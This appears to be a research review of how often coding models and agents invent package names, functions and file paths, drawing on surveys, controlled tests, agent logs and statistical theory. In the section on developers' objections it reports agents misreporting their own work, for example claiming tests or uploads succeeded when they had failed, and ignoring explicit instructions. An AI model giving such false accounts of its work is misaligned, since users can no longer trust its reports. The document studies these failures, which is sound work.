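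Respondents may not know which model they used. In the web developers' survey, some named Microsoft's Copilot as their model, but Copilot is an assistant that can run several models. Bos and Tolinski also doubt that 49% of respondents run AI on their own computers, and think many misunderstood the question. If people confuse the model with the assistant, a survey can't reliably show which models hallucinate most.

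A larger sample doesn't correct for who chooses to answer. Greif warns in the survey announcement that developers who already use and care about AI are probably more likely to fill in a survey about it. Our World in Data notes that Stack Overflow finds its respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list. With 7,258 randomly chosen respondents, the margin of error would be only about 1.2 percentage points. But if hallucinations bothered 30% of developers, and those developers were twice as likely as others to respond, the survey would put the figure at about 46%, and a sample ten times larger would have the same bias.

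Researchers can correct some of these distortions by weighting the answers. If they know that one programmer in ten mainly uses rare libraries, they can give that group a tenth of the total weight. In the first year of the invented example, this would recover the true average of 0.71% exactly, because the volunteers in each group had the same rate as everyone else in it. In a real survey, people who had just lost an afternoon to a function the model had made up might be more likely to answer than colleagues who used the same libraries without trouble. Weighting by library, language or years of experience would not correct for that.

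## How often do models invent package names in controlled tests?

A controlled test can measure the share of outputs that contain a hallucination, which surveys and forum posts cannot. Researchers send the same prompts to several models and look up every package name in the responses. Package registries are public lists, so software can check hundreds of thousands of responses. No such list covers every function in every version of every library, so the best-known tests leave out invented functions, arguments and files.

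### The models of 2023 and 2024

The usual starting point is *We Have a Package for You!*, which Spracklen and colleagues published at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They tested three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 13 open models, none of them newer than mid-2024. Half of the prompts were popular Stack Overflow questions. The other half were coding requests written by a language model, each based on the description of a widely downloaded package. The researchers tested 14 models in both Python and JavaScript and two in Python only, producing 576,000 code samples.

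These tests produced 2.23 million package names, and 440,445 of them (19.7%) were not in the registry. On average, the commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named and the open models 21.7%. Individual results ranged from 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo in Python to 35.71% for CodeLlama 7B in JavaScript.

The design of a test can matter as much as the choice of model. In an earlier, smaller test, Lanyado found rates of 24.2% for GPT-3.5 and 22.2% for GPT-4. Spracklen and colleagues measured 5.76% and 4.05% for the same two models in Python.

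They also reran 500 Python prompts that had produced an invented package, ten times each. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. A programmer who reruns a prompt may therefore get the same invented package every time or not see it again.

### How a name gets into the count

Before looking up packages, researchers have to work out which ones a response refers to. An install command includes the package's name, but an import statement may use a different one. For example, the package `Pillow` is imported as `PIL`.

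Spracklen and colleagues therefore ignored import statements and collected names in three ways:

1. They searched each response for install commands.
2. They gave the code back to the model that had written it and asked which packages it needed.
3. They gave the model the original request again and asked which packages would help with it.

They then compared the names with lists of all PyPI and npm packages from 10 January 2024, and counted any missing name as invented.

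According to the study's detailed results, only about 3% of the names came from install commands. The rest came from the two follow-up questions, so the study mainly measured how well models list packages on request. The wording may also have encouraged models to invent names, because if there was any code to examine, the answer had to begin with a package name, even if the code didn't need a package.

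A model in that position might name a module from Python's standard library, such as `json`, which comes with the language. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, point out that these modules aren't in any package registry, so a simple lookup counts them as invented. They tested eight small open models and found that this mistake could inflate the Python rate by up to 9.4 percentage points. They say that earlier evaluation methods have the same flaw, so the 2024 rates for Python may be too high.

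Churilov repeated the test in April 2026 with the same prompts but a different way of collecting and checking names:

1. Software extracts names from install commands and import statements.
2. It discards stray text, standard-library modules, names that the registry's rules forbid, and import names that a published table links to real packages.
3. It looks up each remaining name in two independent ways, then repeats both lookups at least 12 hours later. A name counts as absent only if all four lookups fail to find it.
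4. If the package exists, the software compares its creation date with the date of the response. A name still counts as invented if somebody registered it only after the model had written it.

In one of Churilov's examples, the prompt was for code to set up a monitoring toolkit. Claude Haiku 4.5's code loads `@opentelemetry/auto` and `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`, but only the second exists on npm. These lines count as two package mentions, one of them invented, and the whole generation counts as containing a hallucination.

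The method still misses some invented names because it reads only the first name in a command like `pip install requests flask pandas` and ignores installers such as `uv` and `yarn`. It can also flag real names as invented, because the table of import names has only about 1,157 entries.

### The results for five newer models

Churilov tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Each answered about 40,000 prompts once, for a total of 199,840 generations. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all the earlier figures. In that version, invented names made up 3.63% to 5.02% of package mentions and appeared in 2.15% to 3.39% of generations. The table shows the rates per mention.

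| Model | Both languages | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% |

All five models invented package names more often in Python than in JavaScript, usually by a factor of two or three. The gap is wider per response, with rates of 3.85% to 5.88% in Python and 0.59% to 1.11% in JavaScript, partly because the JavaScript responses name fewer packages. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the published rates imply about one package mention per Python response and half as many per JavaScript response.

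Unrecognised import names could explain part of the difference, since they are mainly a problem in Python. But to explain all of it, they would have to make up more than half of Haiku's remaining Python cases and about two-thirds of Sonnet's.

### Why the figures fell by a fifth

The first three versions of the paper gave rates of 4.62% to 6.10% of mentions. Churilov had checked the names against lists from 2025, which lacked newer packages, and had treated the import names of real packages as package names.

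Adding up the corrections for all five models, the number of invented mentions fell from 7,955 to 6,363, a drop of 20%.

| Reason for removing a mention | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Correct import name of a real package | 906 |
| Name that the registry would not accept | 305 |
| Package that already existed when the model named it | 299 |
| Status that Churilov could not establish | 75 |
| Other | 7 |

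Excluding the names in the second row is debatable. Attackers can't use a name that contains a space, because nobody can register it, and many such names probably come from faulty extraction. But if a model did write one in an install command, it referred to a package that does not exist. Restoring all 305 names would raise the overall rate by only about 0.2 percentage points.

The figure in the first row may still be too low. A name that appeared in even one install command stayed in the count, apparently along with any correct imports of the same name.

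### Which model is worst depends on the denominator

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention and the lowest per generation, mainly because it declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of prompts. Those responses mention no packages, so they don't affect the rate per mention, but they count as generations without a hallucination.

The last column of the table leaves them out. For GPT-5.4-mini, the calculation is 2.15% / (1 − 0.3151) ≈ 3.14%.

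| Model | No usable code | Rate in all generations | Rate in generations with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 2.34% | 2.37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8% | 2.75% | 3.39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 3.39% | 3.69% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.0% | 2.66% | 2.71% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.5% | 2.15% | 3.14% |

On this third measure, GPT-5.4-mini is in the middle. Per mention, its gap with Claude Haiku 4.5 is the largest of any pair, at 1.38 percentage points. Per generation, the gap is 0.20 points in the other direction and is not statistically significant.

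The right measure depends on the purpose. A programmer who wants to know how often a package on the screen is fake needs the rate per mention. One who wants to know how often a response will cause trouble needs the rate per generation, but probably without the empty responses, since someone who gets no code usually asks again. The empty responses are also not necessarily failures. Spracklen and colleagues told models to reply "None" if a question needed no code, and if Churilov kept that instruction, some of the models were following it.

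Djire and colleagues calculate the rate in two ways, which can give different results. The pooled rate divides all invented names by all names, while the per-prompt rate averages the share of invented names for each prompt. If one response names a single package, which is invented, and another names nine real ones, the pooled rate is 10% but the per-prompt rate is 50%. A prompt with no packages in its answer counts as zero in the per-prompt rate, so a model can lower that rate by answering less often.

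### Have models improved since 2024?

Churilov concludes that the newer models match the best commercial models of 2024, and that open models have caught up. Both conclusions are plausible, but the comparison is weaker evidence for them than it appears.

The paper compares Haiku's 3.63% with GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%, but Haiku's figure covers both Python and JavaScript, while GPT-4 Turbo's covers only Python. In Python alone, Haiku's rate is 4.38%, higher than GPT-4 Turbo's. In JavaScript, Haiku's rate is 2.04%, about half of GPT-4 Turbo's 4.00%. Taken at face value, the figures show better results in JavaScript and slightly worse results in Python.

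The evidence that open models have caught up comes from one model, DeepSeek V3.2. It is far larger than the open models of 2024, which mostly had between 1 and 34 billion parameters. The improvement could therefore be due to size, and small open models may not have improved as much. It is also uncertain which DeepSeek model Churilov tested. The company's service was supposed to be running V3.2, but some of its responses identified the model as `deepseek-v4-flash`.

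Both studies used the same prompts, but two patterns reversed. In 2024, every model tested in both languages invented package names more often in JavaScript than in Python, while in 2026 every model did so more often in Python. Spracklen and colleagues found higher rates on Stack Overflow questions than on model-written requests in 29 of their 30 tests, but Churilov found lower rates on the Stack Overflow questions for all five models tested.

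| Source of the prompts | Invented mentions, five models of 2025–26 |
|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, before 2023 | 2.28% |
| Stack Overflow, 2023 | 3.10% |
| Model-written, packages popular before 2023 | 4.79% |
| Model-written, packages popular in 2023 | 5.44% |

Churilov suggests that newer models have learned npm's naming conventions better than Python's more varied ones. The different methods of collecting names could also explain both reversals. Many Stack Overflow questions need no package, and neither does much of the JavaScript that runs in a browser. The follow-up questions in the 2024 study required a package name anyway, whereas Churilov counted only names that appeared in the response. Running both methods on the same responses would show how much of the change comes from the models themselves.

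Even among the newer models, the choice of prompts affects the ranking. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate of the five on the older Stack Overflow questions, at 1.52%, and the highest on requests about packages popular in 2023, at 6.28%. Nobody has shown that everyday requests resemble the model-written prompts more than the Stack Overflow questions, so it does not follow that tests based only on curated questions underestimate the rate in real use, as Churilov infers. Each model-written prompt describes what a particular package does, and that package may be obscure, while a typical programmer may mostly use popular libraries.

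Both kinds of prompt have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training. Churilov expects this to lower the measured rates. Training could also raise the rates, because Spracklen and colleagues committed to releasing the code that the older models generated, and a newer model trained on that code could have learned the package names they invented.

### The 104 names that all five models invent

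The five models invented 2,282 different names, and 104 of these appeared in the output of every model. Those 104 are less than 5% of the different names but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or 42%. Of the 104, 88 are missing from PyPI and 16 from npm. About half (54) differ by one character from the name of a real package.

In the 2024 study, 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models. The newer models also often invent different names. On average, two of them share about 22% of the names that either one invents. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini overlap the most, sharing 344 of 1,005 names.

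A name that several models produce may be real rather than invented. Models that know a library well should all write its correct import name, so a detector that treats import names as package names will flag the same names in every model's output. Churilov's corrections removed 26 correct import names from the shared list, but the four Ember imports are still on it. Even if all 104 names were false alarms, about 2.5% of the package mentions would still be invented.

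Churilov was able to check whether people register invented names once a list of them becomes public, because the shared names were online by mistake from 30 April to 7 November 2026. During that time, people registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each group. In the main comparison, which used only similar names, people registered none of 87 published names and two of 101 unpublished ones. The groups were small, so the test could have detected only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%.

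At least one of the newly registered packages contained malware. A simple check in November would have counted all 25 names as real, although none of the packages existed when the models wrote the names in April.

### What the result covers

Churilov's test is good evidence against the claim that package hallucinations had disappeared by April 2026. The rate was still a few percent after a correction removed a fifth of the cases, and it appeared in models from four companies. The prompts were also not designed to provoke hallucinations, unlike those of Dasu and colleagues, which asked for fictional packages and produced much higher rates.

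But the test covers only single responses from models that could not look anything up or run their code. The two Claude models did not use extended thinking, in which a model works through a problem before answering, and GPT-5.4-mini ran at its minimal reasoning setting to save money. Some of the five models were also small and cheap. The test therefore measures emitted hallucinations under fairly unfavourable conditions, and it does not measure how many survive when coding agents write the code.

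*Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026) measured how often GPT-5 and several coding agents invented packages when given ordinary instructions. Invented packages appeared in 1.28% of GPT-5's responses to one set of the 2024 Python prompts, and in 8.17% on a separate measure of install commands. They appeared in 2.02% of outputs from Claude Code and about 1% of those from the agents OpenCode and OpenHands. In separate tasks, Claude Code ran an install command for an invented package 3.33% of the time. These results are consistent with a low but persistent rate, but the two GPT-5 figures differ by a factor of six, so neither is a reliable estimate for the model in general.

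Sonatype, which sells tools for managing packages, tested models on the related task of recommending which version of a package a project should upgrade to. In *Grounded Intelligence Is Key to Safe AI Software Development at Scale*, 27% of GPT-5's nearly 37,000 recommendations were for versions that do not exist. According to Compare the Cloud, roughly one recommendation in 16 was hallucinated in a later round that included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2.

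These rates are not comparable with Churilov's, because an invented version of a real package is a code hallucination but not a package hallucination. A version number is also easier to get wrong than a well-known package name. The newer models increasingly recommended making no change, which avoids naming a false version. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from models attempting less, as with GPT-5.4-mini's empty responses.

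None of these tests includes GPT-6.2 Astra or the other leading models of December 2026. Repeating Churilov's test on them would not be especially expensive, since the original cost about $1,160 in model fees.

### How a measured figure turned into a wrong one

In June 2026, a post on Daniel Vaughan's blog about OpenAI's Codex described the 2024 study as an analysis of 2.23 million code samples, 19.7% of which contained at least one invented package. Both figures come from the study, but they refer to package names. The study had only 576,000 code samples.

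The study does not report what share of samples had at least one invented package. There were about 3.9 names for every sample, so if the inventions had been independent, the share would have been

1 − (1 − 0.197)^3.9 ≈ 57%.

Invented names tend to cluster, which would lower the share of samples containing one. Most of the names also came from the follow-up questions, not from the code. The 19.7% therefore cannot be converted into a share of samples.

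The figure is also a poor guide to current models. The three OpenAI models produced only 17% of the names, so the overall rate mostly reflects the open models of 2023 and 2024. In Churilov's test of newer models, 2.15% to 3.39% of generations contained an invented package, far fewer than the 20% a programmer might expect from the earlier figure.

The security company Endor Labs gives the same 19.7% in a table but correctly describes it as a share of package references.

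Correct quotations can also go out of date. Vaughan's post repeats Churilov's original range of 4.62% to 6.10%, which was the latest available in June. The abstract of a 6 October conference talk, listed by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026), gives the same range. It also refers to 199,845 prompts, but there were about 40,000, each answered by five models. Churilov replaced the range a month later, but the abstract and the blog post still show the old one.

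## What do the logs of coding agents show?

As evidence, logs fall between anecdotes and controlled tests. An agent's log can record every command the agent ran and every error that followed, including errors it corrected before anybody noticed, which forum posts leave out. A collection of logs also has a known size, so researchers can calculate error rates. But most logs are private, and the public ones may not be typical because they come from benchmarks or from people who chose to share their work.

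### Tool calls that rely on something missing

The most direct count comes from *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, October 2026), a pilot study that looked for tool calls that assume something the agent's working environment does not contain. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as opening a file or running a command. One call imported `env` from a module that has only `Env`. Another imported `textual.src`, although the project's folder was `src/textual`.

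The researchers started with 80,036 public runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix bugs in Python projects. For each bug they kept at most one failed run and one resolved run, which left 3,560 failed and 838 resolved runs with 120,801 tool calls. They labelled these in two stages:

1. Software picked out calls that had ended in a relevant error or that the agent's file editor had rejected.
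2. Two of the researchers separately compared each of these calls with the project's files as they stood just before it, and a third settled disagreements.

The logs contained 9,595 confirmed hallucinated calls, about 8% of the total. At least one occurred in 46.6% of the failed runs and 32.3% of the resolved ones. Failed runs were also longer, averaging 30 calls against 16, which probably explains some of the gap. The rates per call are closer, at 8.2% in failed runs and 6.2% in resolved ones.

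The hallucinated calls also cluster strongly within runs. If they were independent, about 90% of runs would contain at least one, but only 44% did. The table shows what the agents got wrong.

| What the call assumed | Hallucinated calls | Share of all runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| A file or folder, when using the editor | 3,469 | 21.5% |
| A package or module | 2,346 | 15.7% |
| A function or other name in the code | 1,677 | 10.7% |
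| A command format or editor state that the agent's tools did not support | 1,411 | 5.1% |
| A file or folder, when running a command | 688 | 5.7% |
| A particular version of a dependency | 4 | 0.02% |

These figures overstate how often the models invented things. A call counts as hallucinated if it needs a package that is not installed, even if the package is real. In a later experiment, for example, agents kept trying to use `numpy`, a well-known Python package, where it was not installed. Another agent's script imported `repro_app`, which the agent had not yet created. A perfect debugger could install `numpy` and write `repro_app`, so both would be code errors under Dasu and colleagues' test. A wrong file path may also be a guess that the agent expected to check.

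The third row comes closest to what programmers mean by an invented function. It accounts for 1.4% of all tool calls and affects about one run in nine. But the study misses some hallucinations, such as a false comment or a real package used for the wrong purpose, because the first stage looked only for errors.

Researchers reported in July 2026 that coding assistants with tools also invent the names of code repositories.

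The main weakness of the pilot study is the age of its models. The paper does not name them, but the company Nebius published the runs in 2024, so the models are at least about two years old. Shan and colleagues also built a detector that checks each call before execution, and tried it on 475 runs by a newer and fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B. The detector flagged 79 of these runs, or 17%.

That is much lower than 44%, but the detector misses some hallucinations that human reviewers would find. In earlier tests it caught 72% of the hallucinated calls in failed runs and 53% of those in resolved runs. If it missed as many affected Qwen runs as it flagged, the true share would be 33%. The comparison suggests that newer agents make fewer such calls, but we can't tell how many fewer, especially since the tasks may have differed in difficulty.

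### What happens after the error

Shan and colleagues used the same logs to measure how well the 2024 agents recovered. They followed 1,606 episodes that began with a hallucinated command and had an identifiable target, such as a module or file. In about 70% of them, the agent eventually ran the intended command successfully with the right target, after a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens.

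In the other 30%, the agent never retried the command. It carried on for a median of 18 more steps and, according to the paper, eventually failed the task. Some of these hallucinations may not have survived in the code, since the failed command may have been part of a temporary script or the agent may have dropped that approach. It is also unclear how many of the failures the hallucinations caused, since a difficult bug could make an agent both guess more and fail more.

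The 79 flagged Qwen runs are a better test of how much harm the errors did. The researchers replayed each run up to the flagged call, then blocked the call and told the agent what was missing. With these warnings, the agent solved 48 of the 79 tasks, the same number as without them, but the warnings cut its average time by 16% and its token use by 12%. On these tasks, hallucinated calls seem mainly to have wasted time and money, though a sample of 79 is too small to rule out a modest effect on success.

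Agents sometimes invent another name after being warned about the first. In a separate test, agents were warned about 100 hallucinated calls and successfully replaced 95. In four of the five failures, they replaced the missing name with a similar one that the package didn't have either.

An error can also affect the session after the agent has corrected it. Cursor, which makes the code editor of the same name, says its agent often recovers from failed tool calls, but the errors stay in the text that the model reads at each later step. The company says this wastes tokens, and that accumulated mistakes make the model's later decisions worse. A corrected hallucination may therefore contribute to a different mistake that nobody would trace back to it.

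### Logs that developers chose to share

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects coding sessions with users who can change the request or complain about the result, which benchmark runs lack. The developers had installed Entire, an open-source tool that logs their work with coding agents and links each session to the code they commit (save to the project's permanent history). By September 2026 the collection held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories, with over 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls.

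These developers adopted a new tool early and agreed to publish their logs, so they probably differ from most programmers. About 69% of the sessions use Claude Code, and about 16% come from Entire's own repository. The collection leaves out companies' private code, where Pradel expects models to hallucinate more.

It also leaves out sessions in which the developer discarded everything the agent wrote, because Entire publishes a log only with a commit. Somebody who gave up because the agent kept inventing functions would be missing. Baumann and colleagues calculate how much this could change another measure, a success rating from 0 to 100 that a language model gave each session. The average was 73, but it would be 59 if 20% of all sessions were missing and deserved a zero.

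In the collection, 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote ended up in a commit, and users deleted most of the rest. The figure was 44.3% in the first release, in April. Agents may have improved, but the sample had also changed. The number of repositories had more than tripled, and the share of sessions using Claude Code had fallen from 85%.

Neither figure measures how many hallucinations survive. Users delete working code when they change their minds, and they may keep a line with a false comment. The share of hallucinations that disappear could therefore be much higher or lower than the 40.6% of lines that do.

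### What developers objected to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) analyzes 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. Of these, 5,785 came from the early version of SWE-chat. The other 14,789 came from SpecStory, a tool that saves conversations with coding agents as text files, which some developers publish with their code.

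The researchers counted a failure only if the developer corrected the agent or complained. GPT-5.4 read each session and extracted 29,896 possible failures. A second pass rejected 46% of them, most often because the supposed failure was a missing action that the agent could have taken outside the saved conversation. Even a published log may therefore omit some of the agent's steps. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 failures and judged 93% of those 200 to be genuine.

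The most common complaint, in 38% of episodes, was that the agent had ignored an explicit instruction. Faulty code was the problem in 18% and badly formed commands in 3%. An episode could have more than one label. There was no label for invented names, so an invented function would probably count as faulty code and an invented path as a badly formed command, but both labels also cover ordinary mistakes.

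Another group, making up 22.6% of episodes, does contain false content. In these episodes, the agent misreported its own work, for example by saying that a test or upload had succeeded when it had failed. One agent announced that all ten tasks were complete, but when the developer tried the new feature, it gave an error about a missing database column. The announcement was false, but the missing column was probably a code error, since a debugger could fix it by adding the column. Most false reports in this group seem to exaggerate what real code does rather than refer to something invented.

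Agents can also make the opposite mistake and deny that real files exist. When a developer shared errors from several source files, one agent replied that those files did not exist in the current project, but the next build failed on the same files.

The 22.6% is a share of the failures that developers objected to, not of all sessions. It amounts to about 3,640 episodes, or one for every six sessions. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation Transluce that found agents overselling their success in only 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. The two counts used different criteria, and a single session can contain several episodes, but the first rate is nearly ten times the second.

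Counts of objections vary just as widely. Baumann and colleagues classified about 46% of user prompts to Claude Code as pushback, including prompts that supplied missing information. Tang and colleagues found five episodes per 100 messages in sessions with command-line agents, which run in a terminal and include Claude Code. The two studies share some data, so most of the ninefold difference probably comes from what each group counted as an objection.

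### Did the rate fall?

According to the fitted trend, the failure rate in the 20,574 sessions fell by about 12 episodes per 100 developer messages between February 2025 and April 2026. Some of the drop probably came from a change in tools. Agents built into code editors had about 13 episodes per 100 messages and command-line agents had five, and command-line sessions became more common later in the period. But even a complete switch from editor agents to command-line agents would lower the rate by only about eight, so developers probably also objected less often to the same kind of tool.

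The trend in false reports is less clear. The share of episodes with a false report rose, but when Tang and colleagues analysed editor and command-line sessions separately, the rise was not statistically significant in either group. False reports can also become less frequent while their share of episodes rises. For example, if episodes fell from ten to five per 100 messages and the share with a false report rose from 20% to 25%, false reports would fall from 2 to 1.25 per 100 messages.

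The study also can't show which models improved, because SpecStory's files don't record which model was used, and almost 95% of the labelled responses in the SWE-chat part came from Claude models.

Because a failure is counted only when the developer objects, the data leave out errors that nobody noticed, errors that the agent fixed without saying so, and errors that a developer corrected by hand without comment. Tang and colleagues expect corrections by hand to hide small coding mistakes more than ignored instructions, because people usually have to tell an agent that it has ignored an instruction. An invented function that takes ten seconds to replace is the sort of mistake that would go unrecorded. The number of objections could also fall because developers had stopped checking.

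If a session contained at least one episode, the next session in the same repository had a 52% chance of containing one too, compared with 34% after a session without any. Sessions from the same repository are therefore not independent.

### Figures from everyday use

Companies that run coding agents have far more data than any public collection contains. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu et al., 2026) analyses a sample of GitHub Copilot use in the United States during the first week of June 2026, covering 3.2 million users, 13.5 million sessions and 775 million tool calls. The data include which tool the agent used and whether the call succeeded, but omit the code, the command and the error message to protect users' privacy.

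File reads and searches succeeded almost 100% of the time. The success rate was roughly 73% for running commands, building programs and using one of the editing tools. A turn is a user's request and everything the agent does in response. About 9% of turns involved repeated failures and retries, and these typically needed 36 calls to the model, about four times the normal number.

The 27% is an upper limit on the share of these commands that failed because of a hallucination, and the true share could be far smaller. Commands also fail because of ordinary bugs and lost network connections. An agent often builds a program to find out what is broken, so a failed build can be a useful result.

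The success rate of file reads is more informative. A wrong path in the editor was the most common type of hallucinated call in the 2024 runs, so a success rate near 100% in 2026 suggests that agents now guess fewer paths, or that their tools help them find files first. But reads made up 35% of all tool calls, so even a 0.1% failure rate would mean about 270,000 failed reads in the sample in one week. One company's data could therefore contain many invented paths even if almost no user ever saw one.

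A log that records only whether an action finally succeeded can also miss a hallucination. Ronacher found that Claude Code ignores unknown fields, accepts some alternative names for a tool's arguments, and tries again after some badly formed calls, so an action can succeed even when the model invented an argument.

### Has the loop solved the problem?

The four main sets of figures measure different points between the model's first output and a developer's complaint.

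| Figure | Point of counting | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated calls in SWE-agent runs | Emitted | Includes missing but real packages, and omits hallucinations that cause no error |
| Failed calls in GitHub Copilot | Emitted | Includes every other cause of failure |
| Lines of agents' code that SWE-chat users committed | Surviving | Does not show which lines contain a hallucination |
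| Objections in SpecStory and SWE-chat sessions | Noticed and reported | Includes many other problems, and omits what developers overlooked or fixed silently |

The logs give some support to Ptacek's claim that agents correct invented functions before users notice. Almost a third of the SWE-agent runs that fixed the bug contained a hallucinated call. The Qwen agent solved as many tasks without advance warnings as with them. If a hallucination stops a program, the error message usually seems to be enough for the agent to recover, though recovering takes extra time and tokens.

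Some problems in the logs reached developers uncorrected. A developer objected in every episode in the study by Tang and colleagues, and about 2,870 episodes involved faulty code, a category that includes misused APIs. Nobody has counted how many of these relied on something that did not exist. If 1% did, developers complained about such code roughly once in 700 sessions; if 20% did, once in 36. Both figures leave out cases that developers missed or fixed without comment.

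That study is weak evidence of how often agents correct themselves, because it included an episode only if the developer objected and so excluded nearly all the errors that agents fixed alone. Among the included episodes with a visible resolution, agents had corrected themselves in only 3%, and 91% required a complaint from the developer.

The loop also depends on an error message, which some hallucinations never produce. The SWE-agent study could not count such cases, and they would appear as successes in the Copilot data.

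To measure how many hallucinations remain in the code that developers keep, researchers would have to follow each one from the agent's first output onward. None of these studies does that, although the SWE-chat logs contain both the tool calls and the commits.

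## Why would a low rate persist, and can it be brought to zero?

Models still invent names when they write code, although coding agents recover from most of those that cause an error. Statistical theory helps explain why training on text leaves some hallucinations, but it doesn't imply that they are inevitable in a finished tool. Researchers have already built a method that entirely prevents invented package names in install commands.

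### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model trained only to predict text will invent some kinds of fact at a predictable rate, even if its training text contains no falsehoods. Their proof covers arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. The name of a library function is arbitrary, since `fetch_rows` could have been called `get_rows`, whereas anyone who knows arithmetic can work out that 17 is less than 252.

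The proof applies to calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often things occur in text. If a calibrated model gives several statements a probability of one in 1,000 each, then on average each makes up one in 1,000 statements in similar text. New text will mention some real functions that the training text never did, so a calibrated model must give some probability to names it has not seen. It cannot distinguish the real ones from the false ones, so if false names far outnumber real ones, most of that probability goes to false names.

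The share of fresh statements that concern unseen facts is roughly the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once, a result known as the Good–Turing estimate. In its simplest form, the bound holds with at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ *s* − *m* − 300*F*/*H* − 7/√*n*.

Here *s* is the share of facts that appear once, *m* measures how miscalibrated the model is, *F* and *H* are the numbers of true facts and plausible false ones, and *n* is the number of training documents, each stating at most one fact.

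Suppose that a million documents each name one function in some library, and that 100,000 of these functions appear only once. Then *s* is 10%. If the model is perfectly calibrated and there are a million plausible false names for every real one, the bound is 10% − 0.03% − 0.7%, or about 9.3%. If only 0.5% of the functions appear once, the bound is negative, so it sets no minimum rate of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that appear many times in its training data, which fits programmers' complaints about rare libraries.

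The bound is also uninformative if there are only 1,000 plausible false names for every real one, because the third term is then 30%. It assumes that all unseen names are equally likely to be real and, on average, equally common in new text. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without the second assumption, the error term grows with the training set until the bound is useless.

### Tests that reward guessing

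Developers train models further after this first stage, partly to reduce hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the bound to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". It also argues that common tests encourage guessing at this later stage. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of remembering a function name correctly, guessing earns 0.1 points on average, while saying "I don't know" earns none.

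Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed work this way, including SWE-bench, which gives credit only if a model's bug fix passes the tests. They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. At a threshold of 90%, the deduction is nine points, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right would lose eight points on average.

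For a coding agent, though, pass-or-fail scoring can also encourage checking. An agent that reads the library's source code before calling a function is more likely to pass the tests than one that guesses. But as Kalai and colleagues point out, the agent still has an incentive to guess when a search finds nothing useful, because giving up earns no points.

### What changes when an agent can look things up

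Kalai and Vempala explicitly deny that hallucinations are inevitable, although the title of their 2023 paper suggests it. The 2025 paper gives a simple counterexample, a program that answers only calculator problems and a fixed list of questions, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Several of the bound's assumptions also don't hold for a coding agent.

| Assumption | Does it hold for a coding agent? |
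|---|---|
| The model is calibrated | Often not, because later training can reduce calibration |
| Answers depend only on what the model learned in training | Not if the agent reads the installed library or searches a registry |
| Facts follow no pattern | Only partly, because libraries reuse names such as `read_csv` and `read_json` |
| Facts never change | No, because libraries rename and remove functions |
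| The training text contains no falsehoods | No, because public code and forum answers contain mistakes |

The second failure matters most. Kalai and Vempala say their analysis supports consulting a database of facts while generating text. They also find no clear statistical reason for a model to contradict a document it has been given, since software could check the output against that document. The last two failures make hallucinations more likely, so real models working from memory may hallucinate more than the bound suggests.

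A test of ordinary requests is consistent with this. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) reports how six models responded to 189 prompts from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of tasks that require libraries. After the researchers accounted for packages whose import name differs from the package name, the rate of invented packages was close to zero. Churilov found a rate of a few percent with prompts that often described one particular package. The rate may be higher there because the tasks were less common, but the two studies also used different models and methods.

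### Why code invites invented names

Libraries change after a model's training ends. SciPy, a scientific library for Python, removed its function `scipy.histogram`, so code that calls it now fails. A model that writes this call has not invented the name, but it may invent one when it tries to adapt to a change. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 270 changes to Python libraries that came after the models' training. With a short note describing the change, about 75% of the programs at least tried to follow it, and 43% of those ran. With full documentation, that share rose to 66%. Some programs failed to follow a change because the model invented a function, and others because it ignored the change or used an old function.

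These models, GPT-4o-mini and some open ones, are old by late-2026 standards, so current agents may do better. *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (2026) tested 16 models on code for three versions of Qiskit, a quantum computing library, and their scores for matching the right version still ranged from 0.02 to 0.85. The middle version was the hardest, perhaps because models confused it with the other two.

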